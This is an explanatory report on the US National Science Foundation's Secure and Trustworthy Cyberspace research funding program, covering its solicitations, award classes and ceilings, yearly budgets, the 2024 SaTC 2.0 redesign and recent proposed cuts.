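# NSF's Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace program: solicitations, award sizes and budgets since 2012

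## What is SaTC, and how does money reach a project through it?

Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC) is the US National Science Foundation's (NSF's) main program for funding university research on cybersecurity and privacy, including the security of machine learning. NSF began it in fiscal year 2012 as an investment shared among several of its directorates, its main divisions by field of science. SaTC replaced Trustworthy Computing, a security program in the computing directorate. In December 2024, NSF renamed it Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace, or SaTC 2.0.

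Congress created NSF in 1950 as an independent federal agency "to promote the progress of science". It runs no laboratories and works mostly by giving grants, which make up about a quarter of federal support for basic research at academic institutions. It receives about 55,000 proposals a year and funds roughly 11,000, or one in five. These figures come from the program's current solicitation, or formal call for proposals, *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (SaTC 2.0)* (NSF 25-515).

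### What the program funds

SaTC 2.0 is about trust in cyberspace, which NSF defines as confidence in security, privacy and resilience, particularly against people who intend harm. Whether a project fits the program depends largely on whether it involves an adversary. Every research proposal must describe a specific risk, malicious intent or threat scenario. NSF steers work on ordinary reliability, where there is no attacker, toward its other computing programs. It also excludes proposals that deal mainly with offensive techniques.

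Within those bounds, subjects range from cryptography and integrated circuits to digital forensics and the economics of security. One of the five broad topics in the solicitation is cybersecurity and artificial intelligence. It covers attacks on AI systems, attackers' use of AI, and the use of AI to detect attacks, so a project under that heading need not be about machine learning security.

Four directorates take part in SaTC. Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE) has the largest role, contributing three research divisions and its office for research computing infrastructure. Eleven of the 17 staff members NSF lists as program contacts work in CISE. Mathematical and Physical Sciences (MPS) takes part through its mathematics division, whose field underlies cryptography and the theory of privacy. Social, Behavioral and Economic Sciences (SBE) brings expertise on how people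 and organizations behave when someone tries to deceive or rob them. STEM Education (EDU) covers teaching and security workforce training. NSF has since reorganized EDU from four divisions into two clusters.

Engineering used to be a fifth participating directorate. GrantExec's *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace*, a commercial copy of the program's October 2021 listing, still includes it. Lewis-Burke Associates' *Funding Opportunity* (2024), a Washington consultancy's summary of the new call, noted that Engineering had not joined SaTC 2.0. Its departure took little money from the program. NSF's budget request for fiscal 2023 put Engineering's SaTC spending for 2021 at $3.25 million, about 2 percent of the agency-wide total. Engineers can still apply, since eligibility depends on an applicant's institution and job, and hardware security remains on the list of topics.

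### From solicitation to grant

Suppose two computer scientists at an American university want $900,000 over four years to study attacks on image classifiers. They first choose a designation, which identifies the type of proposal. Theirs is RES, for research, which allows budgets of up to $1.2 million. The alternatives are EDU, for education projects, and SEED, for small projects on special topics that NSF occasionally announces in notices called Dear Colleague Letters.

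Even below the ceiling, a larger budget can bring more requirements. Because the pair are asking for more than $600,000, they must attach a plan for working together and, since they belong to a computing department, a plan for broadening participation in computing. NSF can return the proposal without review if either is missing. They also supply up to six keywords, the first from a fixed list, to help NSF find suitable reviewers. The closest entry for this project would be "data science, ML, and AI", which doesn't distinguish between machine learning as the target of an attack and as a tool.

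The university submits the proposal on the researchers' behalf. NSF accepts proposals from accredited two-year and four-year colleges with a US campus, and from US nonprofits directly tied to education or research, such as museums, research laboratories and professional societies. Companies cannot apply. Each principal investigator (the researcher who leads a project), co-investigator and other senior member must hold a tenured or tenure-track post, or a primary, full-time, paid research or teaching job, at the US campus of an eligible organization. NSF makes exceptions for family and medical leave.

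A university may submit any number of proposals, but a person may appear in a leading or senior role on at most four in any 12 consecutive months: two RES, one EDU and one SEED. NSF returns a fifth proposal, or a third RES proposal, without review. The practical limit is currently three because NSF has stopped accepting EDU proposals, and it accepts SEED proposals only while it is inviting them through a Dear Colleague Letter.

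NSF sets two target dates a year, the last Monday in September and the last Monday in January. It will accept a proposal on any day, but one that misses the target date may also miss that round's review meeting. Applicants must also follow the version of NSF's general proposal guide that is current when they submit. The University of California, San Francisco, advised its researchers that, starting December 8, 2025, a supplement to the guide took precedence over older guidance.

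Reviewers then judge the proposal on its intellectual merit (its potential to advance knowledge) and its broader impacts (its potential to benefit society). For RES projects, they also consider whether the scope justifies the money. In a notice on its review process, NSF lowered the minimum to two reviews per full proposal and encouraged program officers to arrange no more reviews than they need to reach it. The solicitation's description of review by three to ten people from outside NSF is therefore out of date. McKenzie (2026), in *FYI science policy briefs*, reported that in some cases only one of the two reviewers has to come from outside the agency. Review panels also became optional under rules that took effect on December 15, 2025, according to *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report* by COSSA, an association of social science organizations.

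The reviewers only advise. A program officer weighs their comments and recommends an award or a refusal, and the director of the relevant division decides. NSF aims to answer within six months of the target date, but it set that goal before it lost much of its staff. *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes to Merit Review* (Cobb, 2026) reported that the agency was at 65 percent of its February 2025 staffing. A favorable decision commits no money until a grants officer has checked the business and legal side and issued the award to the university. Researchers who hire a student before then do so at their own risk.

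### Fiscal years and two kinds of grant

The federal fiscal year runs from October 1 to September 30 and is named for the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 began on October 1, 2026. If NSF keeps to six months, it will answer proposals for the September target date in late March and those for the January date in late July, so both rounds fall within the same fiscal year's budget.

How much of that budget a project uses depends on the type of grant. With a standard grant, NSF commits the whole sum up front. With a continuing grant, it commits a first installment, usually for a year, and says it intends to add more if funds are available and the work is going well. Suppose the two computer scientists win their $900,000 in fiscal 2027. If it is a standard grant, NSF takes all $900,000 from the 2027 budget. If it is a continuing grant in equal installments, NSF takes $225,000 from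 each of four annual budgets. In both cases the university spends the money gradually, as it pays salaries and buys equipment.

This is why a project's total budget is a poor guide to what NSF spends on it in a given year. Adding up the full value of every award that starts in 2027 would overstate that year's spending on new continuing grants and omit the installments NSF owes on older ones.

### Four figures that can all look like "the budget"

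Four kinds of number turn up in discussions of SaTC's money, and they are evidence for different things.

| Figure | Where it comes from | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Budget request | NSF sends it to Congress as part of the president's budget | What the administration wanted to spend |
| Appropriation | Congress passes it as law, divided into broad accounts | How much NSF may commit across a whole account |
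| Actual spending | NSF reports it in a later budget request, after the year has ended | How much NSF committed that year to work it counts as SaTC |
| Anticipated funding | NSF estimates it in a solicitation | What NSF expected to have for awards when it issued the call |

The budget request comes first and is the least reliable guide to what happens. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), dated April 3, asked for $4.86 billion for the whole agency, but Congress decides the amount. Widder (2026), in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, compared twenty years of NSF's budget history and concluded that the appropriations committees never stopped defending the agency, even as its standing in the executive branch collapsed. A low request therefore does not prove that there will be a cut. An appropriation is binding, but its research account covers all the fields NSF funds,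 so it is a poor guide to any one program's funding.

Actual spending is the strongest of the four, but NSF publishes it late. In NSF's request for fiscal 2023, the latest actual figure for SaTC was from 2021, and the 2022 column was blank. A footnote also warned that the amounts might overlap with those for other topics and programs, so the same dollar may appear in more than one table.

Applicants see the anticipated funding, which is $60 million a year in NSF 25-515, "dependent on the availability of funds". People often call this sum "SaTC funding", but they also use that term for the NSF-wide SaTC line in the budget requests, which was $139.31 million for fiscal 2021. The NSF-wide line is larger because it adds up cybersecurity spending across directorates, including CyberCorps, a scholarship program for students who go on to work in government. The difference between the two figures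 is therefore not evidence that funding fell.

### Whether the program is open now

NSF 25-515 was still open in late November 2026. NSF's entry on Grants.gov, the federal government's site for grant announcements, is *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (NSF SaTC)* (2024), and it lists a closing date of January 25, 2027. That day is the last Monday in January, the regular target date, and NSF last updated the entry on October 5, 2026, a week after the September target date. NSF therefore probably moves the closing date forward after each round, in which case the January date is not final.

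Education (EDU) projects are the exception. In July 2025 NSF announced that SaTC remained active but was not accepting EDU proposals while NSF revised that part of the program, and told applicants to watch for an updated solicitation. NSF has since directed EDU applicants to two other programs, one for computing education research and the other for CyberCorps scholarships, which now also cover AI.

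Wider changes at NSF may yet affect SaTC. Stone (2026), writing as NSF's acting head, announced in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* that the agency was consolidating its funding calls and would try other ways of reviewing proposals, such as letting a single reviewer champion one that a panel might reject. But none of the dozen new calls in NSF's *August 2026 Notices of Funding Opportunity for Foundational Research* (2026) replaces SaTC, and the only one from the computing directorate is for large projects on the future of computing.

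Grants.gov has also carried a second posting under the program's new title, number 359501, with awards from $50,000 to $3 million. The $3 million maximum almost certainly does not come from a newer call, where it would matter to applicants. Sweetspot, a site that tracks government contracts and grants, has a copy of the posting, *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace*, that lists total funding of $69 million and follows the wording of the program before SaTC 2.0. GrantExec's copy of the October 2021 posting lists the same total, minimum and maximum. If postings are numbered in order, number 359501 is also older than NSF's *Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE): Future Computing Research* (2025), which is number 360149 and opened on July 25, 2025.

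All this suggests that someone reposted the old entry under the new name. The $3 million figure was doubtful even in 2021, because the description in the same posting limited research projects to $1.2 million.

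## What kinds of award has SaTC offered, and how large could each be?

The $3 million maximum in the old posting probably came from the Large project class, which NSF had just suspended. NSF 21-500, the solicitation for fiscal 2021, allowed Large projects of up to $3 million. In October 2021, NSF replaced it with NSF 22-517 and stopped accepting Large proposals (NSF 2021). Whoever filled in the posting may have kept the earlier figure.

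Until SaTC 2.0, researchers chose a size class as well as a designation. The size class limited the total award over the life of the project. A three-year Small project at the old limit of $500,000 had about $167,000 a year. Education proposals had their own limit instead of size classes.

### What the designations meant

CORE was the designation for research and covered most of the program. NSF introduced it for fiscal 2017 in NSF 16-580, putting technical and social research under one label. Before that, proposals carried "perspectives", which mostly followed academic fields. The first SaTC solicitation, NSF 12-503, had three: Trustworthy Computing Systems (TWC), Social, Behavioral and Economic (SBE), and Transition to Practice (TTP). Applicants could combine them. Under NSF 12-596, a computer security project with an economics component had a title beginning "TWC SBE", and the perspective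 listed first affected how NSF reviewed the proposal.

TTP funded prototyping, testing and trial deployment to move finished research into use. In the early years, NSF also offered an add-on for research projects whose results might be ready for use by the end of the grant. It raised the normal ceiling by $167,000 for Small projects and $400,000 for Medium ones, so a Medium project could reach $1.6 million. For fiscal 2013, NSF extended the add-on to the largest projects, at up to $750,000 (Gianchandani, 2012, *New Secure and Trustworthy Computing Solicitation Issued*).

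NSF dropped the TTP perspective in NSF 13-578 but kept the add-on. The perspective had returned by June 2015, when Cybertelecom (2015), an internet policy blog, reposted the next round's announcement. TTP became a designation for Small and Medium projects in fiscal 2017 and remained one through NSF 24-504.

For a few years, hardware security had its own label, STARSS (Secure, Trustworthy, Assured and Resilient Semiconductors and Systems), which NSF ran with the Semiconductor Research Corporation, an industry consortium. STARSS began as a separate call in fiscal 2014, and NSF moved it into the main solicitation a year later with NSF 14-599. Only Small projects could use it. NSF removed the label for fiscal 2019 in NSF 18-572 and directed hardware proposals to CORE.

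EDU projects include new courses, virtual laboratories, security competitions and research on how students learn cybersecurity. The first solicitation had no education category. NSF added one the following year with a ceiling of $300,000 over two years, then raised the ceiling to $500,000 over three years for fiscal 2019. The next solicitation, *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC)* (NSF 19-603), cut it to $400,000. From fiscal 2021, a team that paired a security expert with an education researcher could again ask for $500,000.

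SaTC also funds some awards outside these designations. NSF's slides on its fiscal 2019 plans list early-career awards, research experiences for undergraduates, and workshops.

### What each size was for

NSF designed Small projects for one or two investigators with at least one student or postdoctoral researcher. Medium projects could support several students or postdocs. Applicants for a Medium award had to justify the cost and persuade reviewers that the team would achieve more than its members would separately. The Medium ceiling stayed at $1.2 million from fiscal 2012 onward, so inflation reduced what it could buy.

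Large and Frontier projects were for what NSF called "grand challenge" research. Each project needed a long-term goal that a collection of Small and Medium projects could not reach with similar resources. NSF generally wanted them to involve several disciplines or institutions, but under 21-500 it would also consider a Large project that studied one problem in one discipline in depth.

Frontier projects were the closest SaTC came to funding research centers. For fiscal 2018, under NSF 17-576, applicants had to discuss their idea with a program officer before submitting a proposal. They also had to budget for a project director or coordinator and plan practical steps to bring underrepresented groups into computing.

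NSF considered each proposal for funding within its size class, so a two-person study did not compete directly with a proposed center. The table shows the classes in each main solicitation.

| Solicitation | First fiscal year | Designations or perspectives | Research ceilings and maximum durations | Education ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF 12-503 | 2012 | TWC, SBE, TTP | Small $500,000, 3 years; Medium $1.2 million, 4 years; Frontier $10 million, 5 years | None offered |
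| NSF 12-596 | 2013 | TWC, SBE, TTP, EDU | Same as 2012 | $300,000, 2 years |
| NSF 13-578 | 2014 | TWC, SBE, EDU | Same as 2012 | $300,000, 2 years |
| NSF 14-599 | 2015 | TWC, SBE, STARSS, EDU | Small and Medium unchanged; Large $3 million, 5 years | $300,000, 2 years |
| NSF 15-575, from Cybertelecom | 2016 | TWC, SBE, STARSS, TTP, EDU | Small $500,000, 3 years; others probably as in 2015 | Probably $300,000, 2 years |
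| NSF 16-580 | 2017 | CORE, EDU, STARSS, TTP | Same as 2015 | $300,000, 2 years |
| NSF 17-576 | 2018 | CORE, EDU, STARSS, TTP | Small and Medium unchanged; Frontier $5 million to $10 million, 5 years | $300,000, 2 years |
| NSF 18-572 | 2019 | CORE, EDU, TTP | Small $500,000, 3 years; Medium $1.2 million, 4 years | $500,000, 3 years |
| NSF 19-603 | 2020 | CORE, EDU, TTP | Same as 2019 | $400,000, 3 years |
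| NSF 21-500 | 2021 | CORE, EDU, TTP | Small and Medium unchanged; Large $3 million, 5 years | $400,000 or $500,000, 3 years |
| NSF 22-517 | 2022 | CORE, EDU, TTP | Small $600,000, 3 years; Medium $1.2 million, 4 years | $400,000 or $500,000, 3 years |
| NSF 24-504 | 2024 | CORE, EDU, TTP | Same as 2022 | $400,000 or $500,000, 3 years |
| NSF 25-515 | 2025 | RES, EDU, SEED | RES $1.2 million, 4 years; SEED $300,000, 2 years | $500,000 or $600,000, 3 years |

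The fiscal 2016 amounts marked "probably" are inferred from the next solicitation, which lists NSF's revisions to 15-575. None of those revisions changed a size class or a ceiling. The ceilings for 2012 to 2015 leave out the transition add-on.

### How the largest awards disappeared

NSF changed its largest award category several times. In the first solicitation, it declined to fund "large" projects and asked for at least two Frontier projects instead. For fiscal 2015, it replaced Frontier with Large and cut the maximum award from $10 million to $3 million. It still required goals that smaller projects could not reach, so the standard for applicants stayed much the same.

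NSF brought back Frontier awards for fiscal 2018, with a minimum of $5 million. That left no class for research projects costing between $1.2 million and $5 million. A year later NSF offered neither Large nor Frontier awards, though it expected to offer Frontier again in fiscal 2020, "subject to availability of funds".

Frontiers returned as a separate call, NSF 19-572. George Washington University's funding notice *SaTC Frontiers* (2019) lists awards of $5 million to $10 million in total over up to five years, with letters of intent due on July 5, 2019. A second call, NSF 21-597, offered the same amounts and durations. *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace Frontiers* (2021), an entry in HigherGov's commercial grants database, dates it to July 3, 2021. NSF has archived that call and lists no later version, so it was probably the last.

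NSF had already brought back Large projects in solicitation 21-500, which also covered Small and Medium projects. Large projects had to be CORE proposals, and NSF accepted them only from January 21 to 29, 2021. 2021 was therefore the only year in which NSF issued or held open calls for both Large and Frontier projects.

In NSF 22-517, the agency then raised the ceiling for Small awards from $500,000 to $600,000 and announced that it would not accept Large proposals in fiscal 2022 and 2023. A $550,000 project had previously counted as Medium and could run for four years. As a Small project, it had to finish in three, but its investigators no longer had to submit a collaboration plan.

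NSF's two-year suspension of Large proposals was due to end with fiscal 2023. But solicitation NSF 24-504 offered only Small and Medium projects, and its list of revisions did not mention Large ones. A year later, SaTC 2.0 removed the size classes.

### The SaTC 2.0 redesign

RES replaced CORE, and a single ceiling of $1.2 million over four years replaced the Small and Medium classes. RES now covers both a single researcher exploring an idea and a team running a large study. The old boundary between Small and Medium, $600,000, is the threshold for the two extra plans.

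NSF said it wants applicants to use the wider band to fit the budget to the work, rather than the work to a budget limit, which seems sensible. Under the old rules, a team that needed $620,000 had a reason to trim its project to $600,000 to avoid the Medium requirements. That incentive remains because the paperwork threshold hasn't moved, but projects with smaller budgets no longer have to be shorter, so a $400,000 project can now last four years.

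Small projects may have lost some protection. NSF used to consider them within their own class and publish how many Small awards it expected to make. It now promises "a balanced portfolio of awards at all budget levels" and gives one expected number for all RES awards, so applicants cannot tell from the solicitation how many will be small.

The redesign also changed the other designations:

- **EDU** has a ceiling of $500,000 over three years. A project that is mainly education research can ask for another $100,000 if its team includes both security experts and education researchers. These limits have no practical effect while NSF is refusing EDU proposals.
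- **SEED**, for special topics, offers up to $300,000 over two years. The project description can be only 10 pages, compared with 15 for RES. NSF may ask for a short outline first and invite full proposals from the teams it prefers, or require a particular mix of disciplines.
- **TTP** is gone. NSF now suggests that people who want to put research into practice look to its technology and partnerships directorate. The one program it names as an example is about sharing data while preserving privacy, which would not suit someone with, say, a finished malware detector.

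RES applicants can instead include a Transition to Education plan for turning research results into teaching materials. The plan can cost up to $50,000, which counts toward the project's $1.2 million ceiling, whereas the old transition add-on provided money above the ceiling.

NSF also brought back a submission calendar, with target dates instead of firm deadlines. It had dropped deadlines in fiscal 2019 as a pilot, which it described in its slides as an attempt to increase quality.

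### One project under both sets of rules

If the two computer scientists from the earlier example added an economist and still asked for $900,000 over four years, the request would average $75,000 a year for each investigator, including the cost of any students.

Under the 2022 rules, they would submit a Medium CORE proposal explaining why the work required a Medium budget and how the three of them would achieve more together. They would attach a collaboration plan of up to two pages and, because two of them work in computing, a plan for broadening participation. The proposal would also need a separate section on its relevance to SaTC. NSF would consider it alongside other Medium proposals.

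Under the current rules, the team would submit a RES proposal for the same amount and duration, with the same two plans. The economist would also need a role in the broadening participation plan, because NSF requires every principal investigator and co-investigator to have one. The team would have to define the kind of trust it was studying as well as the threat. Its proposal would no longer have a size class, so NSF could compare it with proposals for $300,000 or $1.2 million.

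The difference is greater if the team cuts its request to $600,000. In 2022 that would have made the project Small and limited it to three years. Now the project can keep all four years, and neither plan is mandatory.

Resubmission has become harder. The 2022 limit of two CORE proposals per person applied to each fiscal year, so a researcher could submit two in September and two more in October. The current limit prevents this because it covers any 12 consecutive months. In 2022, a researcher could also submit one TTP proposal beyond the two CORE proposals.

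For a project of this size, then, the redesign changed the competition more than the money. The same is not true for a center.

### What is left for center-scale work

A Frontier project could receive up to $2 million a year for five years, and a Large project up to $600,000 a year. A RES project, now the largest kind, can receive up to $300,000 a year for four years, less than a sixth of the Frontier annual maximum.

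A center would need nine RES awards to reach $10 million. NSF would review each proposal separately, and the limit on proposals per person would apply. Even if enough proposals succeeded, the awards might not start together or pay for a shared director. NSF intended Frontier projects for goals that a collection of smaller projects could not achieve with similar money. If NSF was right that such goals need a single large project, SaTC no longer has a type of award for them. Water Online's *NSF Announces $78.2M To Support Frontiers Of Cybersecurity, Privacy Research* describes one project SaTC used to support, a center on trustworthy machine learning that was awarded $10 million over five years.

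It is less clear whether this is bad for the field. The $10 million for one center could fund eight RES projects at the ceiling, or 16 at $600,000. Many security problems suit a small team, and spreading the money makes the program less dependent on a few large projects. The loss matters most for work that needs shared equipment, long-term data collection or many specialists. Teams doing such work must now look outside SaTC, for example to the computing directorate's 2026 call for large projects on the future of computing, which is not a security program.

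NSF gave no reason for suspending Large projects in its revision notes for 22-517, and none for leaving them out of 24-504 or 25-515. The funding it anticipated stayed at $69 million a year from 21-500 to 22-517. A shortage of money is still possible, because part of the budget may already have been committed to earlier grants, and NSF had made the return of Frontier in 2020 depend on funds. NSF may instead have preferred to make more awards with the same money, but the solicitations don't give enough information to tell.

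## How much has SaTC had to spend each year, and how many awards has it made?

From 2015 to 2021, NSF spent about $80 million a year on SaTC outside education, with almost no change before adjusting for inflation. The NSF-wide SaTC budget line rose from $124.71 million to $139.31 million over the same years. All of that growth was in education, which includes CyberCorps.

### The yearly totals

The table shows SaTC's NSF-wide budget line in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. "Education" is the share from the STEM Education directorate, formerly called Education and Human Resources. "Outside education" is the rest, nearly nine-tenths of which comes from the computing directorate.

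| Fiscal year | Type of figure | Total | Education | Outside education | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Actual | 113.37 | 44.98 | 68.39 | NSF, 2014 request |
| 2013 | Actual | 108.01 | 41.26 | 66.75 | NSF, 2015 request |
| 2014 | Estimate | 124.75 | 45.00 | 79.75 | NSF, 2015 request |
| 2015 | Actual | 124.71 | 45.04 | 79.67 | NSF, 2017 request |
| 2016 | Actual | 129.78 | 49.98 | 79.80 | NSF, 2018 request |
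| 2017 | Actual | 136.53 | 54.95 | 81.58 | NSF, 2019 request |
| 2018 | Actual | 134.33 | 55.09 | 79.24 | NSF, 2020 request |
| 2019 | Actual | 134.50 | 55.33 | 79.17 | NSF, 2021 request |
| 2020 | Request | 128.34 | 55.09 | 73.25 | NSF, 2020 request |
| 2021 | Actual | 139.31 | 59.99 | 79.32 | NSF, 2023 request |
| 2023 | Request | 159.31 | 75.00 | 84.31 | NSF, 2023 request |

Only the eight rows marked "Actual" show what NSF committed. The table leaves out 2022 and the years after 2023.

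Research funding rose substantially only once, between 2013 and 2015, when the computing directorate raised its contribution from $59.00 million to $70.56 million. That contribution then stayed near the same level and was $70.81 million in 2021. The social sciences directorate gave $4 million in every year with an actual figure except 2017, when it gave $4.3 million.

US consumer prices rose by about 14 percent between 2015 and 2021. The $79.32 million NSF spent outside education in 2021 was worth about $69 million in 2015 dollars, a real cut of 13 percent. This makes it a little more likely that NSF stopped taking Large proposals because money was short, although it could have funded a few large projects and fewer small ones on a flat budget.

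### What NSF asked for and what it spent

For five years there is both a request and an actual figure, again in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Total requested | Total spent | Requested outside education | Spent outside education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 99.75 | 124.71 | 74.75 | 79.67 |
| 2017 | 149.75 | 136.53 | 79.75 | 81.58 |
| 2018 | 113.75 | 134.33 | 73.75 | 79.24 |
| 2019 | 129.00 | 134.50 | 74.00 | 79.17 |
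| 2021 | 124.91 | 139.31 | 72.78 | 79.32 |

NSF's requests varied far more than its spending. It requested $149.75 million for 2017 and $113.75 million for 2018, but its actual spending fell by only $2.2 million. Outside education, it spent more than it had requested in each of the five years. Actual spending for 2020 was therefore probably nearer $79 million than the $73.25 million requested.

Most of the large gaps between requested and actual spending were in education. For 2015, NSF requested $25 million for CyberCorps in its main budget and another $20 million in a separate initiative. It spent $45.04 million on education, almost exactly the total requested. The main SaTC table for that year left out the $20 million, so it seemed to show a cut that did not happen.

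### CyberCorps' share

NSF counts CyberCorps toward SaTC's goal of training cybersecurity researchers and professionals. In its budget request for fiscal 2017, NSF reported that CyberCorps had supported more than 2,300 students since 2002, and over 1,700 of them had graduated and gone to work in federal agencies. CyberCorps had also made more than 200 grants to help colleges teach cybersecurity.

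In 2021, the education part of the SaTC line was the whole CyberCorps budget, $59.99 million. Education's share of the line grew from 36 percent in 2015 to 43 percent in 2021, and would have reached 47 percent under the 2023 request. The total is therefore a misleading measure of research funding, which fell by $350,000 between 2015 and 2021 while the total grew 12 percent.

The source of funding for SaTC's own education projects, labeled EDU, is less clear. If CyberCorps took up the whole education part, nothing was left there for them. The 2015 request has the same problem, since the education part and the CyberCorps request were both $25 million, even though NSF was offering EDU awards at the time.

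CyberCorps money most likely paid for at least some of the EDU awards. For 2016, NSF planned to use CyberCorps for research and development in cybersecurity education, including new learning modules, and EDU projects do similar work. NSF counted 19 CyberCorps projects and 11 SaTC education projects separately in 2013, but two competitions can draw on the same budget. The computing directorate may also have paid for some EDU awards, and the yearly totals don't rule that out.

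Subtracting the education part therefore probably removes some EDU projects along with the scholarships. The remainder is a reasonable estimate of research spending, but not of the solicitation's whole budget.

### What the solicitations offered

NSF gives applicants a smaller figure, the anticipated funding. In NSF 24-504, the last solicitation before SaTC 2.0, NSF expected $69 million a year for about 90 awards. Multiplying the expected number of awards of each type by the maximum size for that type, then adding the results, gives the same total.

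| Type of award | Expected number | Ceiling | Number times ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDU | 15 | $400,000 | $6 million |
| Small | 45 | $600,000 | $27 million |
| Medium | 30 | $1.2 million | $36 million |
| Total | 90 | | $69 million |

The match depends on the standard EDU ceiling of $400,000. With the higher EDU ceiling of $500,000, the total would be $70.5 million.

NSF seems to have assumed that every award would be for the maximum amount. If so, $69 million was the total value of a year's new awards over their full duration. That would be close to what NSF commits in one year only if NSF started a similar mix of projects every year. In that case, the 75 Small and Medium awards would use $63 million of the roughly $79 million outside education, leaving about $16 million for early-career awards, workshops and other projects outside the main competition.

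In the current solicitation, NSF expects to make about 75 awards with $60 million, an average of $800,000 each. The two computer scientists' request for $900,000 would be $100,000 above that average. Spread over four years, the average award is $200,000 a year, close to the $192,400 that NSF estimated for its average annual research grant in fiscal 2025.

This time NSF can't have assumed that everyone would ask for the maximum, because 75 awards at $1.2 million would cost $90 million. A mix of 50 projects at $600,000 and 25 at $1.2 million would cost exactly $60 million, but NSF has not said it used this mix.

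SaTC 2.0 cut the total number of awards from 90 to 75, but 15 of the earlier 90 were for education. If all 75 awards now go to research, the number of research awards is unchanged and the money for them has fallen by about 5 percent, from $63 million to $60 million. If the 75 include education projects, there are fewer research awards than before. NSF set these numbers before it stopped accepting EDU proposals, so in practice research may get all of the money for now.

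### How many awards NSF has made

NSF published counts of actual awards for the program's first two years. In 2012, it funded 61 proposals from the SaTC solicitation, six related early-career awards and 43 CyberCorps projects. That makes 61, 67 or 110 awards, depending on which groups you count.

The next year, NSF funded 34 Small projects, 13 Medium, three Frontier, 13 early-career awards and five workshops, or 68 in all. NSF's breakdown of that year's awards by subject adds up to about 85 because it includes the 19 CyberCorps projects.

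Three of the 50 awards in 2013 were for Frontier centers, and these could have taken almost half of the money. If every project had received the maximum for its size, leaving out the transition add-on, the Frontier projects would have cost $30 million, the Medium ones $15.6 million and the Small ones $17 million.

NSF has also given two much larger running totals for SaTC, one of more than 3,800 awards in ten years and another of nearly 3,000 projects worth about $1 billion.

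Collaborative projects could account for the difference of about 800 between the totals. When researchers at several universities work on one project, NSF can give each university its own award, so a project shared by three universities may count as three awards. About 27 percent of the 3,000 projects would have to be shared if each shared project involved two universities, or 13 percent if each involved three. Both percentages are plausible, but the totals may also cover different years or kinds of award.

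Both running totals probably include many smaller items, such as workshops, exploratory grants and awards that other programs share with SaTC, and perhaps grants inherited from Trustworthy Computing. Collaboration doesn't explain why the totals are so high. Three thousand projects in ten years is 300 a year, more than three times the 90 awards NSF expected under 24-504. Even with CyberCorps included, NSF counted only 110 awards in 2012. The average award also suggests that the totals include smaller items, since $1 billion divided by 3,000 projects is about $333,000 each, well below the $500,000 that a Small project could request for most of the period.

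The $1 billion is also hard to match to the yearly budgets. For 2012 to 2021, the NSF-wide line adds up to about $1.27 billion, using the estimate for 2014 and the request for 2020, or about $770 million without education. The $1 billion lies between the two, so it probably includes some education money or covers a longer period. The range of 60 to 90 is a better guide to how many research projects SaTC starts in a year than either running total.

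### Terminated grants

In April 2025, NSF began ending grants that it judged no longer matched its priorities, including research on misinformation. SaTC awards were among them.

The program was vulnerable because NSF had encouraged this work. In February 2022, NSF invited proposals on information integrity, and its fiscal 2023 budget request included plans to keep funding studies of how manipulated information spreads and why people trust it. Two years earlier, NSF had planned a SaTC research network on deepfakes and the spread of information online.

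Terminations are hard to see in yearly spending figures. Ending a standard grant from 2022, for example, does not reduce the 2025 total. NSF usually can't put the unspent money into a new SaTC award, because Congress gives it only two years to commit most research funds. The university loses the money, which it may have been relying on when it hired students.

### The proposed cuts

NSF dropped the separate SaTC chapter from its two most recent budget requests, although their acronym lists still include SaTC. The yearly table therefore has no new entry, and there is no count of the SaTC awards NSF made in 2025 and 2026. The budgets of the computing directorate and CyberCorps are the closest substitutes.

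In NSF's *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress* (2025), the administration proposed $346.27 million for computing, down from $989.35 million in the 2024 plan. Every computing division would have lost 65 percent, so the cuts did not single out cybersecurity. CyberCorps would have fallen from $63 million to $21.71 million.

The budget would have cut the computing directorate's AI spending by only 17 percent, to $284.54 million. That would have left $61.73 million for all other computing research and infrastructure, barely more than the $60 million expected for SaTC awards alone. A cryptography project would have been at much greater risk of losing funding than one NSF could count as AI.

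NSF requested the same two amounts for 2027. This time the baseline was the 2025 plan, so the request would cut computing by 63 percent from $932.72 million and CyberCorps by 70 percent from $72.05 million. If SaTC's computing money were still around its 2021 level and were also cut by 63 percent, about $26 million would remain, enough for 33 awards of $800,000.

NSF estimated that, across all fields, the 2027 request would pay for 2,100 new research grants, compared with 5,800 in the 2025 plan. The share of research proposals funded would drop from 18 percent to 7 percent.

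The 2027 request would also close the social sciences directorate, which has put about $4 million a year into SaTC, only 5 percent of the program's money outside education. NSF would move the directorate's continuing grants to other parts of the agency if they fit the administration's priorities. The other directorates might not replace the social research that the $4 million helps pay for.

### What Congress enacted

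Congress rejected the cut proposed for 2026, giving NSF $8.75 billion instead of the requested $3.9 billion. It kept the main research account at $7,176.5 million, the same as in 2024 and 2025. But it cut the education account, which has traditionally funded CyberCorps, by 20 percent, from $1,172 million to $938.25 million.

NSF's research account stayed flat, but its budget for computing fell. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, found that the six older research directorates, which include computing, lost 16 percent of their funding between 2024 and 2026, while the technology and partnerships directorate gained 46 percent. Congress had said that no directorate should fall more than 5 percent below its 2024 level, but all six of the older ones did.

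Widder's headline figures include cuts of 17 to 40 percent for four of the six, not including computing. Computing's cut was therefore probably between 5 and 17 percent, which would put its 2026 budget at roughly $820 million to $940 million, more than twice the request. SaTC's share could still have risen or fallen, since NSF decides how to divide the computing budget among programs.

Researchers who applied to SaTC in September 2026 are competing for money from the 2027 budget, which Congress has not yet agreed on. McKenzie (2026) reported on November 13, in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, that Senate appropriators had proposed a modest increase for NSF, in contrast to the House. A stopgap law is funding the government until December 11, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

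## How much of SaTC's money has gone to machine learning security?

SaTC spent an estimated $5 million to $7 million a year on machine learning security around 2022, or 6 to 9 percent of NSF's spending on SaTC outside education. This is a rough estimate based on a list of project titles and the cost of one large center, because NSF's budget documents have no separate figure for machine learning security and nobody seems to have published a breakdown of SaTC's awards by topic.

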